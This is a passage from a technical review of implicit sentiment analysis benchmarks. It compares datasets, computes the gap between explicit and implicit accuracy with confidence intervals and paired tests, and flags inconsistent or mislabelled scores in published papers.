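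The spans are more useful for checking which words a classifier depends on. If the classifier labels the apps "negative", a researcher can replace "take seconds to respond" with "respond at once" and see whether the label changes.

### Implicit polarity of events

Russo and colleagues built the CLIPEval dataset for SemEval-2015 from psychologists' lists of pleasant and unpleasant events. It has no aspects or star ratings. Two annotators grouped the events into eight classes, such as legal issues and outdoor activities. They agreed on 59% of the events at first and on 68% after further rules. They left out events that can be pleasant or unpleasant, such as being alone, and descriptions that already state a judgement, such as "Driving skillfully".

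Russo and colleagues then searched newspaper articles for sentences in which "I" or "we" appears with a keyword for one of the events. They selected 1,280 training sentences, 160 per class, and 371 test sentences. Wang and colleagues call the sentences "entity reviews", but they are mostly people's accounts of their own experiences.

CLIPEval's annotators labelled only the event in the main clause. They used "neutral" for events that might not have happened, so "I could take the boys to the sports museum" is neutral even though a museum visit is presumably pleasant. In the SemEval reviews, "neutral" usually means that the writer expresses no opinion. A classifier trained on those reviews could fail on CLIPEval's neutral sentences because it learned a different definition of "neutral".

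All the sentences are supposed to express sentiment implicitly, but some contain strong hints about the label. One negative training example is "It's too cold and I can't ride my bike", followed by "he lamented". Both "too cold" and "lamented" suggest the negative label.

The topic of a sentence is another cue. Sentences about outdoor activities are mostly positive, and those about legal issues are mostly negative. Giving each of the 371 test sentences the most common training label for its topic would get 223 right, or 60%, compared with 42% for always answering "negative".

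Only two teams entered the 2015 competition. The better system, SHELLFBK, compared the grammatical relations in a new sentence with those in the positive, negative and neutral training sentences. Its accuracy was 56.00%, less than the topic rule would achieve. By 2022 the scores were much higher. Wang and colleagues list 82.43% for an attention network and 87.06% for BERT, both trained on CLIPEval's sentences. Their training method reached 88.95%, seven more correct answers than BERT. BERT must use more than the topic, because its score is far above 60%.

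The F1 scores in the same comparison are less reliable. Wang and colleagues list 54.00 for SHELLFBK next to a macro-F1 of 84.74 for BERT. SHELLFBK's 2015 score seems to weight each label by its frequency, because Russo and colleagues give the always-negative program an F1 of 0.25, whereas its macro-F1 would be 0.20.

In *Implicit Sentiment Analysis with Event-Centered Text Representation*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) built a larger event dataset, EveSA, from 3,981 tweets. They chose 18 event types from FrameNet, a database of English word meanings, and collected tweets containing verbs for them. Two annotators marked who did what to whom and gave each tweet a polarity. One tweet about abandonment, "You abandon me for a week to go off on holiday with daddy", is labelled negative.

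EveSA is a weaker test of implicit sentiment. Its largest event type, "Stimulate_emotion", has 865 tweets and covers verbs such as "annoy", and a second emotion type has another 100. Many tweets in these two types state a feeling openly. Zhou and colleagues selected tweets for their event verbs and do not describe removing tweets that contain opinion words, so a researcher would have to do this before using the dataset. Event type also partly predicts polarity. Giving each tweet the most common label for its event type would be right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always answering "negative".

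### Opinions and facts in economic news

News articles contain fewer openly stated opinions than reviews, but the facts they report often have clear implications. In SENTiVENT, a corpus of English business news from 2016 and 2017, annotators marked explicit and implicit sentiment from an investor's point of view. Calling a dividend "top-notch" is explicit praise, while a rise in Boeing's share price after news of higher production is positive only to a reader who knows how companies and markets work.

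The annotators gave a polarity to reports of company events, such as a rise in revenue, and separately marked other expressions of sentiment. According to *SENTiVENT Metric*, the page for the corpus's scoring program, the training and validation data contain 5,256 event mentions and 3,341 other sentiment expressions. The second group includes both opinion words and factual statements that fit none of the event types, so the two groups don't separate explicit from implicit sentiment. Anyone using the corpus to measure the gap would first have to add that distinction.

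In the first experiments on SENTiVENT, the best language model labelled 76% of the marked expressions correctly. When models had to judge every clause, including those without sentiment, the best accuracy was 65% and macro-F1 was 57. The experiments did not score explicit and implicit expressions separately. An extraction model did much worse on SENTiVENT's news than on SemEval reviews with explicit opinions, but the two datasets also differ in vocabulary and subject, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of implicit sentiment.

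Many of the model's errors would have seemed correct to a person who read the same text. One sentence reports that Ford expected earnings of $1.45 to $1.70 in 2018. The annotators labelled it negative because the article later mentions higher expectations, but the model was given only the extract. Annotators also agreed less about events (a kappa of 0.65) than about the separately marked expressions (0.78).

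Two other news corpora show how much the annotators' instructions matter. *Exploring Implicit Sentiment Evoked by Fine-grained News Events*, by Van Hee, De Clercq and Hoste, studied 1,735 Flemish newspaper articles labelled for the sentiment that the events evoke. Lexicons of opinion words were not enough to predict this sentiment, and trained classifiers, including BERT, did better. *From Human to Scalable Annotation*, a 2026 paper by Petrocelli, Rollin and colleagues, used 800 Italian articles on the economy and told annotators to judge the tone and not the facts. A calm report of a recession could therefore be neutral, so these labels cannot test whether a model infers sentiment from facts. Agreement among seven annotators was also low, with a kappa of 0.24.

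### Matching the benchmark to the question

| Question | Data | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Does the gap persist under different annotation rules? | Laptop-ACOS | Use named aspects and score only the polarity |
| Does it persist for other products? | Books and clothing in MEMD-ABSA | Report macro-F1, because 70–75% of the judgements are positive |
| Does the classifier use the words that imply the opinion? | Shoes-ACOSI | Give credit for partly correct spans |
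| Can a classifier infer whether an event is pleasant? | CLIPEval | Compare its accuracy with the 60% available from the topic |
| Can it infer sentiment from business facts? | SENTiVENT | Provide the whole article, and separate explicit from implicit expressions |

Laptop-ACOS is the best choice for a researcher who can add only one dataset. Its explicit and implicit examples come from the same reviews, so the researcher can measure the gap between them directly, and its implicit subset is large. Because it contains only laptop reviews, it can't be used to test whether a result extends to news or personal experiences.

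CLIPEval is better for that purpose, but it has no explicit subset. Subtracting a model's CLIPEval accuracy from its accuracy on explicit restaurant reviews would not measure the explicit-implicit gap, because the texts, the training data and the meaning of "neutral" also differ. A fair comparison would need newspaper sentences in which speakers openly state their feelings about the same kinds of event.

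## Measuring the gap

When the explicit and implicit examples come from the same reviews, the gap is a classifier's accuracy on the explicit examples minus its accuracy on the implicit ones. In 2021, Li and colleagues reran 14 existing classifiers on the SemEval-2014 reviews, trained five variants of their own, and scored all 19 on each subset. Later papers still copy their figures. The table shows the results for six of the 19 classifiers, with the gap added.

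| Model | Restaurant, explicit | Restaurant, implicit | Gap | Laptop, explicit | Laptop, implicit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAE-LSTM | 84.16 | 53.71 | 30.45 | 75.69 | 37.86 | 37.83 |
| RGAT | 89.45 | 61.05 | 28.40 | 80.17 | 65.52 | 14.65 |
| BERT-SPC | 89.21 | 65.54 | 23.67 | 81.47 | 69.54 | 11.93 |
| BERTAsp | 92.73 | 63.67 | 29.06 | 82.33 | 68.39 | 13.94 |
| BERT-ADA | 94.14 | 65.92 | 28.22 | 82.76 | 70.11 | 12.65 |
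| BERTAsp+SCAPT | 94.37 | 72.28 | 22.09 | 84.70 | 77.59 | 7.11 |

ATAE-LSTM is an attention network, and RGAT is a graph network over a syntax tree. The other four are versions of BERT. BERT-SPC takes the sentence and the aspect as a pair. BERTAsp takes only the sentence, then combines a summary vector for it with the average of the vectors for the aspect's words. BERT-ADA was trained further on text from the same domain, and SCAPT is Li and colleagues' own method of pre-training on rated reviews.

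All 19 classifiers scored lower on the implicit subset in both domains. On the implicit laptop examples, ATAE-LSTM was right 37.86% of the time, while random guessing among the three labels would average 33%. BERT-SPC did much better, but it made as many errors on the implicit restaurant reviews as on the explicit ones, 92 each, even though the explicit subset is more than three times as large.

The gap is hard to interpret without the two accuracies behind it. BERT-SPC has a smaller restaurant gap than BERT-ADA, but BERT-ADA is more accurate on both subsets, so ranking the models by gap alone would favor the less accurate one. The same caution applies to the smaller gaps on laptops. BERT-SPC's gap is 11.74 points smaller there than on restaurants, but about two-thirds of that difference comes from lower accuracy on the explicit examples.

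### Overall accuracy

A model's overall accuracy is the average of its two subset accuracies, weighted by the number of examples in each:

overall = (explicit examples × explicit accuracy + implicit examples × implicit accuracy) / all examples

The restaurant test set has 853 explicit and 267 implicit examples, so explicit and implicit accuracy have weights of 0.76 and 0.24 in the overall score. One extra point of explicit accuracy raises that score about three times as much as one extra point of implicit accuracy. Choosing the model with the best overall score therefore mostly favors accuracy on examples with explicit opinion words.

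On the restaurant reviews, BERTAsp has higher overall accuracy than BERT-SPC (85.80% against 83.57%), a difference of 25 correct answers. It classifies 30 more explicit examples correctly but five fewer implicit ones, so its implicit accuracy is lower (63.67% against 65.54%) and the gap between its explicit and implicit accuracy is more than five points wider. Li and colleagues suggest that the vectors for the aspect's words draw on the nearby context, which may contain the opinion word. On the laptop reviews, BERTAsp classifies four more explicit examples correctly and two fewer implicit ones.

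Five examples are too few to show that BERTAsp is worse at implicit sentiment, but they do show that its higher overall score comes entirely from explicit examples. Similarly, BERT-ADA got 42 more explicit restaurant examples right than BERT-SPC, but only one more implicit example.

### How precise the scores are

Another 267 implicit examples, drawn from other restaurant reviews, would have given somewhat different scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends treating the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions. The standard error then measures how much an accuracy would typically vary from one sample to another. For an accuracy *p* on *n* examples, with *p* written as a fraction, the formulas are:

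standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

95% interval = *p* ± 1.96 × standard error

BERT-SPC's accuracy of 65.54% on the 267 implicit restaurant examples has a standard error of 2.9 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of ±5.7 points. For an accuracy near 70% on the 174 implicit laptop examples, the interval is ±6.8 points. BERT-SPC's accuracy on the explicit restaurant examples has a much narrower interval of ±2.1 points, because that subset is larger and the accuracy is closer to 100%.

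The two subsets contain different examples, so the standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. For BERT-SPC on restaurants, this is √(1.06² + 2.91²), or 3.1 points, which gives its 23.7-point gap a 95% interval from about 17.6 to 29.7. The gap clearly exists, but its size is known only roughly, and nearly all the uncertainty comes from the implicit subset. For BERTAsp+SCAPT on laptops, the gap is 7.1 points and the interval extends 7.0 either way, so it barely excludes zero.

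This simple interval becomes unreliable on small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated tests of 100 questions and found that intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is centred slightly closer to 50% and can't extend below 0% or above 100%. The choice hardly matters at the size of BERT-SPC's test, where 175 correct answers out of 267 give a Wilson interval of 59.7% to 71.0% and a simple interval of 59.8% to 71.2%.

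Sampling error matters more in small tests, such as the one by Fei and colleagues, which compared ChatGPT with GPT-3 on 50 explicit and 50 implicit examples. A model that gets 40 out of 50 right has a 95% Wilson interval from 67% to 89%, so a test this size can reliably detect only a very large difference.

One sentence can contain several aspects, and a model that misreads the sentence may get them all wrong. The formulas above treat every example as independent, so they can make the interval too narrow. Miller corrects for this with a clustered standard error, which allows for correlated results within a group. On one reading test with about 16 questions per passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. On another, with about three questions per passage, it was only 10% larger. Most review sentences have one or two aspects, so the correction is probably modest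 here, but it is easy to calculate by treating each sentence as a group. The standard error of the gap should also be clustered by sentence, since one sentence can supply examples to both subsets.

None of these intervals covers the variation between training runs. Wang and colleagues retrained BERT-SPC and tested it on the same restaurant examples. Their version classified 782 explicit and 171 implicit examples correctly, compared with 761 and 175 for Li and colleagues' version, so the gap was 27.6 points instead of 23.7. This four-point difference comes entirely from implementation and chance in training, and it is as large as many of the improvements papers report.

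### Comparing two models on the same examples

On the implicit restaurant examples, BERTAsp+SCAPT scored 72.28, compared with 67.79 for the best earlier classifier. That lead of 4.49 points amounts to 12 examples, with 193 correct answers against 181. On laptops, its lead over the best earlier classifier was 4.60 points, or eight examples.

Combining the two models' standard errors as if they came from separate tests gives the restaurant lead an interval of 7.8 points either way, from −3.3 to 12.3. This overstates the uncertainty because both models labelled the same 267 examples, so an unusually hard set would have lowered both scores. Miller recommends subtracting the scores example by example and calculating the standard error from those differences. The difference is zero when both models are right or both are wrong, so only examples that exactly one model got right contribute to the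 lead.

A lead of 12 can arise in many ways:

| Only the new model right | Only the old model right | 95% interval for the lead, in points | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 1.3 to 7.7 | 0.01 |
| 21 | 9 | 0.5 to 8.5 | 0.04 |
| 42 | 30 | −1.7 to 10.7 | 0.2 |

The p-values come from McNemar's exact test, which uses only the examples that one model got right and the other got wrong. If the models were equally good, each of these examples would be equally likely to favour either model. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the one observed. A lead of 12 would be surprising in a split of 16 to 4 but not in a split of 42 to 30. It gives a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05 only if there are 30 or fewer such examples.

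A reader cannot tell from the two accuracies alone how many such examples there were, or whether the 4.49-point lead is significant. Anyone with both models' predictions could find out in a few minutes, so publishing the predictions is more useful than publishing an interval for each model. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) similarly concludes that one error bar per model on a leaderboard cannot in general support every comparison between models.

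Showing that one model has a smaller gap than another is harder, because the comparison depends on four accuracies. BERT-SPC's restaurant gap is 5.4 points smaller than BERTAsp's. If the models had been tested on separate examples, the 95% interval for that difference would extend about 8.6 points either way. Because they were tested on the same examples, a paired analysis would probably give a narrower interval, but it also requires each model's predictions on individual examples.

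Language models add another source of noise when their answers are sampled randomly. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such comparisons, warns that two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported difference between two models. Miller advises asking each question several times and averaging the scores before comparing models. On a test of 164 programming problems, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* puts the paired standard error at 4 points without averaging and 1 to 2 points with it. Averaging reduces only the noise in the answers, not the uncertainty from having just 267 implicit examples in the sentiment test.

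### The weighted-average check

The formula for overall accuracy is also a way to check published scores. If all three accuracies come from the same predictions, the two subset scores must reproduce the overall score, apart from rounding. BERT-SPC's restaurant scores pass:

(853 × 89.21 + 267 × 65.54) / 1,120 = 83.57

The check works only when the scores come from the same run. Li and colleagues reran every published classifier to get its subset scores, but they took most of the overall scores from earlier papers. They starred the overall scores they measured themselves. The four classifiers with starred accuracies pass the check in both domains to within 0.01 points.

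The copied scores often don't match the overall scores implied by the subset scores. BERT-ADA's restaurant subset scores imply 87.41 overall, while the table has 87.14. Such mismatches are expected when the numbers come from different runs, and they don't mean that any of the numbers are wrong. But some of the older networks scored several points lower in the rerun than in their original papers, so their subset scores may underestimate how well they can perform.

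RAM, an attention network, has the largest mismatch. Its laptop scores are 75.86 on the explicit subset and 44.25 on the implicit one, identical to those of IAN, another attention network. These scores imply an overall accuracy of 67.24, which matches IAN's starred overall score. RAM's printed overall score is 74.49, higher by about 46 examples. The two models could have tied on both subsets by chance, but a copying error is more likely, and RAM's row is the suspect one. Wang and colleagues reprinted both rows unchanged. RAM's laptop gap is best left out of comparisons until someone reruns the model.

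The mismatch for TransEncAsp is harder to explain because Li and colleagues trained this small network from scratch, so all its scores should come from their own experiments. Its restaurant subset scores of 86.97 and 48.96 imply 77.91 overall, but the table lists 77.10, a difference of about nine examples. This may reflect a typing error or two separate runs, and it is too small to affect the conclusion that the network does badly on implicit sentiment.

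We can also check whether a score corresponds to a whole number of correct answers. Wang and colleagues' own model, ISAIV, scores 81.21 and 78.29 on the laptop data. The second score equals 137 correct answers out of 175, so they must have counted 175 implicit laptop examples, as Nguyen and colleagues did. ATAE-LSTM's 53.71 doesn't correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 267. It may be an average over several runs, which would also explain why it passes the weighted-average check.

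The formula can also recover a score that a paper leaves out. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, report only overall and implicit accuracy. For GPT-4o without worked examples, their restaurant scores of 88.21 and 71.16 correspond to 988 correct answers overall and 190 on the implicit subset. The other 798 correct answers must be on the explicit subset, which gives an explicit accuracy of 93.55 and a gap of 22.4 points.

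### Accuracies labelled as F1

The subset scores that Wang and colleagues label as F1 are accuracies, as their weighted averages confirm. ISAIV scored 92.50 and 69.66 on the restaurant subsets, for a weighted average of 87.05. This matches its overall accuracy, whereas its overall macro-F1 is 81.40. Its laptop scores have a weighted average of 80.41, which also matches its overall accuracy rather than its macro-F1 of 77.25.

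Real macro-F1 scores would pass this check only by coincidence, because F1 is not an average over examples. Suppose a model is tested on two subsets of 100 examples each. In the first, it finds all 90 positive examples with no false positives, so its F1 on "positive" is 100. In the second, it finds five of the 10 positive examples and wrongly labels five others positive, so its F1 is 50. The average of the two scores is 75, but over all 200 examples the model has 95 correct positive predictions, five false positives and five missed positives, which gives an F1 of 95.

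The one exception is micro-F1, which pools the counts for all the labels before calculating precision and recall. When every example has one label and receives one prediction, micro-F1 equals accuracy. The heading "F1" would then be technically correct, but Wang and colleagues name macro-F1 as their measure, and the overall F1 column in the same table contains macro-F1 scores.

The mistake became more serious when Fei and colleagues copied the numbers in 2023. Their table is headed "F1 results", but for the older classifiers it gives macro-F1 scores on all examples and accuracies on the implicit ones. ISAIV therefore appears to do better on the implicit laptop examples (78.29) than on all the laptop examples (77.25). Its accuracy is 80.41 on all the examples and 78.29 on the implicit ones, so it does worse on implicit sentiment, as classifiers usually do.

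Mixing the two measures also distorts the gap. Solving the formula for the missing explicit score with BERT-SPC's restaurant scores from this table, 77.16 and 65.54, gives 80.80. That implies a gap of 15.3 points, but the actual gap is 23.7.

Fei and colleagues' main result has the same weakness. They report a gain of 7.45 points on the implicit restaurant examples, which is their method's 79.73 minus BERTAsp+SCAPT's 72.28. The 72.28 is an accuracy, but they describe the 79.73 as an F1 score, which is consistent with the fact that no whole number of correct answers out of 267 gives that percentage. If it is an F1 score, the 7.45 points are not a gain in either accuracy or F1, and the real gain could be larger or smaller. The same applies to their gain of 5.84 points on laptops.

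Yang, Wang and colleagues repeated the error in *Application of Multiple Chain-of-Thought in Contrastive Reasoning for Implicit Sentiment Analysis* (2025), comparing their F1 scores with the same copied accuracies. Nguyen and colleagues correctly labelled the copied figures as accuracies in November 2026.

Surprising results can also be impossible to check when they are reported as F1. *Causal Prompting for Implicit Sentiment Analysis with Large Language Models* (2025) reports F1 scores of 94.59 on all the restaurant examples and 71.63 on the implicit ones for its method with LLaMA-3. These cannot both be accuracies or micro-F1 scores on this split, because the model would have made about 61 errors on the whole test set but about 76 on its implicit subset. Macro-F1 scores could in principle differ this much if the implicit errors fell mostly on a rare label, but readers would need the model's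 predictions to check.

### Reporting the gap

A sound report gives readers enough information to repeat these calculations:

- the number of correct answers and the number of examples in each subset, so that "175 of 267" accompanies 65.54%
- explicit, implicit and overall accuracy from the same predictions, with a clear mark on any score copied from another paper
- a 95% interval for each subset accuracy and for the gap, with examples from the same sentence grouped together
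- macro-F1 for each subset in a separate column, with the type of averaging stated
- results from several training runs, or several sampled answers per example for a language model, including the spread as well as the average
- for each comparison between models, the number of examples that only one of them got right, separately for each subset
- a file with every model's prediction for every example.

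The formula for accuracy's interval does not apply to macro-F1, so Bowyer and colleagues recommend a simulation. The researcher starts from the counts of correct and incorrect predictions, generates many other sets of counts that are plausible given those results, and calculates F1 for each. The middle 95% of the simulated scores form the interval.

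## Ruling out other causes of the gap

A classifier that relies on opinion words will probably do worse on examples without them, but other causes can produce the same gap. Several may act at once, so the aim is to find out how much each contributes.

| Possible cause | Prediction | Test |
|---|---|---|
| More neutral examples in the implicit subset | For any one label, accuracy is the same in both subsets | Score each label separately in each subset |
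| Wrong or disputed labels | Correcting the labels narrows the gap | Have several people relabel samples from both subsets without seeing any predictions |
| Missing world knowledge | The model also gets the relevant fact wrong when asked directly | Ask about the fact, then add it to the input |
| Too few implicit training examples | Implicit accuracy keeps rising as such examples are added | Train on increasing numbers of them |
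| Sentences that are hard for people | People have a gap too | Measure human accuracy on both subsets |
| Reliance on opinion words | The label changes with opinion words that concern another aspect | Edit those words and leave the rest alone |

### More neutral examples

The implicit subset includes neutral terms that are mentioned without an opinion about them, such as "menu" in a sentence from *SCAPT ABSA* that praises a kitchen for cooking whatever the diner wants, "whether it's on the menu or not". If neutral examples are harder for classifiers than positive and negative ones, classifiers will be less accurate on a subset with many neutral examples, even if opinion words have no effect.

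The papers that introduced and reused the split don't give a polarity breakdown of the implicit examples, but a related dataset allows a rough estimate. *Boundary-Driven Table-Filling with Cross-Granularity Contrastive Learning for Aspect Sentiment Triplet Extraction* (2025) gives statistics for a version of the same reviews that lists each pair of aspect and opinion word with its polarity. In that version, 66 pairs in the restaurant test set and 63 in the laptop test set are neutral. The full test sets contain 196 and 169 neutral aspects, so at least 130 neutral restaurant aspects and 106 neutral laptop aspects should have no opinion word. These would make up 49% and 61% of the implicit subsets.

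The true shares are probably a little higher, because some aspects have two or more opinion words and appear in several pairs. The table below assumes that the average number of opinion words per explicit aspect is the same for all three polarities. The dataset of pairs also omits a few test sentences, so the counts could be off by several examples.

| Subset | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Score for always guessing the commonest label |
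|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant, explicit | 663 | 57 | 133 | 78% (positive) |
| Restaurant, implicit | 65 | 139 | 63 | 52% (neutral) |
| Laptop, explicit | 311 | 54 | 99 | 67% (positive) |
| Laptop, implicit | 30 | 115 | 29 | 66% (neutral) |

The laptop estimate uses the correct count of 169 neutral aspects, which *Exploring ChatGPT-based Augmentation Strategies for Contrastive Aspect-based Sentiment Analysis* (2024) also gives. Using the misprinted 128 in Li and colleagues' table would put the neutral share of the implicit laptop subset at about 37% and make the models appear to do much better than guessing.

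Several published scores look poor against these baselines. On the implicit laptop examples, the graph network RGAT scored 65.52%, about the same as always answering "neutral". BERT-SPC scored 69.54%, only about six more correct answers than always answering "neutral" would give. Nguyen and colleagues report 57.71% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash when prompted to reason step by step, which is below even the lower baseline estimate of 61%. The restaurant results are better, with BERT-SPC at 65.54% against a baseline of about 52%.

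The difference in labels between the two subsets could by itself produce a gap as large as BERT-SPC's. A hypothetical classifier might correctly label 95% of positive examples, 90% of negative ones and 45% of neutral ones, whether or not they contain an opinion word. With the estimated restaurant counts, it would score 90.9% on the explicit subset and 67.8% on the implicit one, a gap of 23.1 points compared with BERT-SPC's 23.7. These rates are invented, and on laptops they would give a gap of 27 points, where BERT-SPC's was only 12. But they show that the restaurant gap alone is not evidence of a shortcut.

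Neutral examples can also hide a shortcut. A classifier that answers "neutral" whenever it finds no opinion word, as most of Fei and colleagues' classifiers did with the tandoori salmon, would be right about the menus but wrong about the salmon. BERT-SPC's 121 correct answers on the implicit laptop examples could include all 115 neutral examples and only six of the 59 others, in which case the model would be almost unable to infer a judgement. The same score could also come from all 59 others and 62 neutral examples, which would make the model excellent at inferring judgements.

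Scoring each label separately would distinguish these cases. A simpler check is to drop the neutral examples and measure the gap on the rest. That leaves only about 128 implicit examples for restaurants and 59 for laptops, so the 95% confidence interval around an accuracy of 65% would be about ±8 points for restaurants and ±12 for laptops.

Models also have trouble with neutral text in other domains. *Reasoning or Overthinking* (2025), a study of financial news, found that the most common error in every configuration was labeling a neutral sentence positive. The human annotators had also found it hard to tell routine company optimism from good news.

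### Wrong or disputed labels

A model that correctly infers a judgement is marked wrong if the annotators recorded a different one. In the laptop reviews, three similar complaints about missing items have three different labels. SemEval's annotators labelled a missing installation disk neutral and a missing DVD burner negative. The third complaint is "The only thing I miss is that my old Alienware laptop had backlit ...", and *Causal Prompting for Implicit Sentiment Analysis with Large Language Models* treats "positive" as the correct answer for the keys. In that paper's illustration, eight of ten sampled chains of reasoning ended in "negative". The paper attributes this to bias in the language model, but the sentence praises the old keys and complains about the new laptop, so either answer is defensible.

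Better inference can lower a model's score, as the installation disk example shows. Nguyen and colleagues trained one version of the language model Gemma-7B on the reviews alone and another on the reviews with explanations from GPT-4o. GPT-4o wrote that the disk's absence was probably inconvenient and so implied a negative view. The model given this explanation answered "negative" and was marked wrong, though many readers would agree with it. The other model answered "neutral" and was marked correct. Over the whole implicit laptop subset, the explanations reduced accuracy from 81.14% to 76.00%. Nguyen and colleagues found many more cases in which the model read sentiment into neutral technical descriptions, which they call over-interpretation.

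Fei and colleagues' prompting method, THOR, asks a model for the implied opinion before the polarity. They sorted the errors models made with it into annotation errors, failures of reasoning and cases that nobody could solve. Flan-T5, an open language model with 11 billion parameters, had an error rate of 48.27% without training on labelled reviews and 12.79% after it. GPT-3, also without such training, had an error rate of 14.68%, and most of its errors were annotation errors. The trained Flan-T5's errors were more often failures of reasoning.

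If annotation problems caused more than half of GPT-3's errors, they affected more than 7% of the cases tested. Fei and colleagues add that the trained Flan-T5 may have learned to reproduce the wrong labels, which would raise its score without improving its understanding. A model that has never seen the training data can't do this, so bad labels probably lower prompted models' scores more than trained models' scores.

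This analysis is suggestive, but it doesn't show that label errors cause the gap. Fei and colleagues don't say how many cases they checked, whether they included explicit examples, or whether the people judging the labels had already seen GPT-3's answers. People who read a fluent explanation first may be more willing to call the official label wrong.

GPT-4o's restaurant results show why the labels in both subsets need checking. GPT-4o made 77 errors on the 267 implicit examples and 55 on the 853 explicit ones, a gap of 22.4 points. If half of the implicit errors and none of the explicit ones came from wrong labels, correcting the labels would reduce the gap to about 8 points. If half of the errors in each subset came from wrong labels, the gap would still be about 11 points. Label errors could therefore account for a large part of the gap, but not all of it under either assumption.

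### Missing world knowledge

Wang and colleagues report that both BERT-SPC and their own model, ISAIV, labelled the complaint "15% gratuity automatically added to the bill" as positive. To recognise it as a complaint, a reader has to know that a gratuity is a tip and that many diners want to decide how much to leave. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model without this knowledge may take "automatically added" for a convenience. The sentence contains no opinion word that could have misled either model, so the error is better evidence of missing knowledge than of a shortcut.

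Li and colleagues consider missing knowledge the main difficulty, because a few thousand labelled reviews can't teach a model enough common sense. They further trained their BERT classifier, BERTAsp, on sentences from one-star and five-star online reviews, 1.56 million for restaurants and 0.51 million for laptops. With an ordinary classification objective, this raised implicit accuracy from 63.67% to 67.79% on restaurants and from 68.39% to 75.86% on laptops. Their full method, SCAPT, instead trains the model to give sentences of the same polarity similar internal representations, and it reached 72.28% on restaurants and 77.59% on laptops.

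The extra sentences give the model facts about restaurants and laptops, but they also give it practice at inferring sentiment, since many of them imply a judgement and all of them have a sentiment label. The experiment can't separate these two effects. It does show that missing knowledge is not the only limit on performance for restaurants, where about half of the improvement came from changing the training objective while keeping the text the same.

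Large language models are a better test of whether missing knowledge explains the gap. GPT-4o, released in 2024, was surely trained on a great deal of text about tipping, yet its restaurant gap was still 22.4 points. Lack of knowledge plausibly explains many of BERT's errors, but it is a weak explanation for GPT-4o's. A researcher could check individual cases by asking the model whether diners usually welcome a compulsory service charge. If it answers correctly but still labels the gratuity positive, it has the relevant knowledge but failed to apply it.

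Some errors that look like missing knowledge have another cause. BERT-SPC labelled "The steak melted in my mouth" negative, which could suggest that it lacked knowledge about steak. But Wang and colleagues found that 83.33% of the aspects that occur with "melted" were labelled negative. That percentage matches five out of six, so it may rest on very few sentences. The model had probably learned an accidental association from its training data, and adding a fact about tender meat might not have corrected the error.

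### Too few implicit training examples

Classifiers might do badly on implicit sentiment because they see little of it in training. In each of the two review collections, fewer than a third of the training examples are implicit. If scarcity causes the gap, adding implicit examples should narrow it, and we don't need a theory about opinion words to explain it.

Results on CLIPEval, the collection of sentences about pleasant and unpleasant events, seem to count against this explanation. BERT-SPC scored 87.06% after training on only 1,280 sentences, not many more than the 1,030 implicit restaurant examples. It made over three-quarters fewer errors than always guessing "negative" would. On the implicit restaurant examples, it made only about 30% fewer errors than always guessing "neutral" would, and on the laptop examples between 10% and 22% fewer.

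These figures suggest that the mixture of training examples limits BERT, as the shortcut explanation predicts. The same type of model learned to infer polarity well from about a thousand examples when nearly all of them required inference, so it has enough capacity for the task. In the review data, more than two-thirds of the training examples contain an opinion word, and a model can reduce its training errors quickly by learning to find that word.

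The two tasks differ in ways that weaken the argument:

- CLIPEval asks for one polarity per sentence. About a third of the implicit restaurant examples share a sentence with an aspect that has its own opinion word, so the classifier must also work out which words apply to which aspect.
- Russo and colleagues left out events that can be either pleasant or unpleasant. Nobody removed the ambiguous cases from the reviews.
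- Only 72 of the 371 CLIPEval test sentences (19%) are neutral, compared with an estimated half to two-thirds of the implicit review examples.
- The topic of a CLIPEval sentence is enough to get 60% of the labels right, and some sentences contain strong hints such as "lamented".
- CLIPEval has more examples of the kind that matters. Of its training sentences, 1,075 are positive or negative. The same estimate from pairs of aspects and opinion words suggests that at most about 610 of the implicit restaurant training examples are, and about 410 of the laptop ones.

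Scarcity could still explain part of BERT's difficulty, although CLIPEval seemed to rule it out, because the reviews may contain only about half as many implied judgements as CLIPEval, or fewer. The comparison shows only that BERT can learn the polarity of described events, so its low scores on the reviews don't come from a general inability to handle sentences without opinion words.

An experiment using only the reviews would avoid all five differences. A researcher could train one BERT model on the 1,030 implicit restaurant examples and another on those plus the 2,572 explicit ones, then compare the two on the implicit test examples. If BERT learns a shortcut from the explicit examples, the model trained without them should do better despite having less than a third of the data. If scarcity is the problem, the explicit examples should help or make no difference. The two training sets would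 need the same mix of polarities, because a larger share of the implicit examples are labeled neutral. Neither Li and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report this comparison.

Wang and colleagues enlarged the training sets by adding altered copies of each sentence, made by randomly swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing words. With eight copies per sentence, BERT-SPC's accuracy on the implicit restaurant examples fell from 64.04% to 50.94%. This is little evidence for or against scarcity as a cause of the gap, since the copies added noise and no new implied judgements.

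### Sentences that are hard for people

Some implied judgements may be unclear to anyone because the sentence supports two readings. A better annotator could not resolve this ambiguity the way they could correct a labelling mistake. If people also score lower on the implicit subset, only the part of a model's gap that exceeds the human gap needs further explanation.

Studies of annotation suggest that people would also do worse on implicit sentiment than on explicit sentiment. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) notes that implicit meanings tend to produce low agreement. Annotators can also disagree about explicit wording. In that study, one annotator found an evaluation in "And I remember we got really badly lost" and the other found none, although "badly" seems to state one. Their different native languages may have affected how they understood the English words.

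In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), pairs of annotators labelling tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, disagreed 1,448 times over whether a tweet was negative or neutral, and 420 times over whether it was positive or neutral. The study attributes this to indirect and ironic phrasing, which can make a negative judgement look like a statement of fact. However, annotators also confused negative and neutral more often in the later batches, which is consistent with their becoming less careful. Low agreement can therefore reflect tired annotators as well as difficult sentences.

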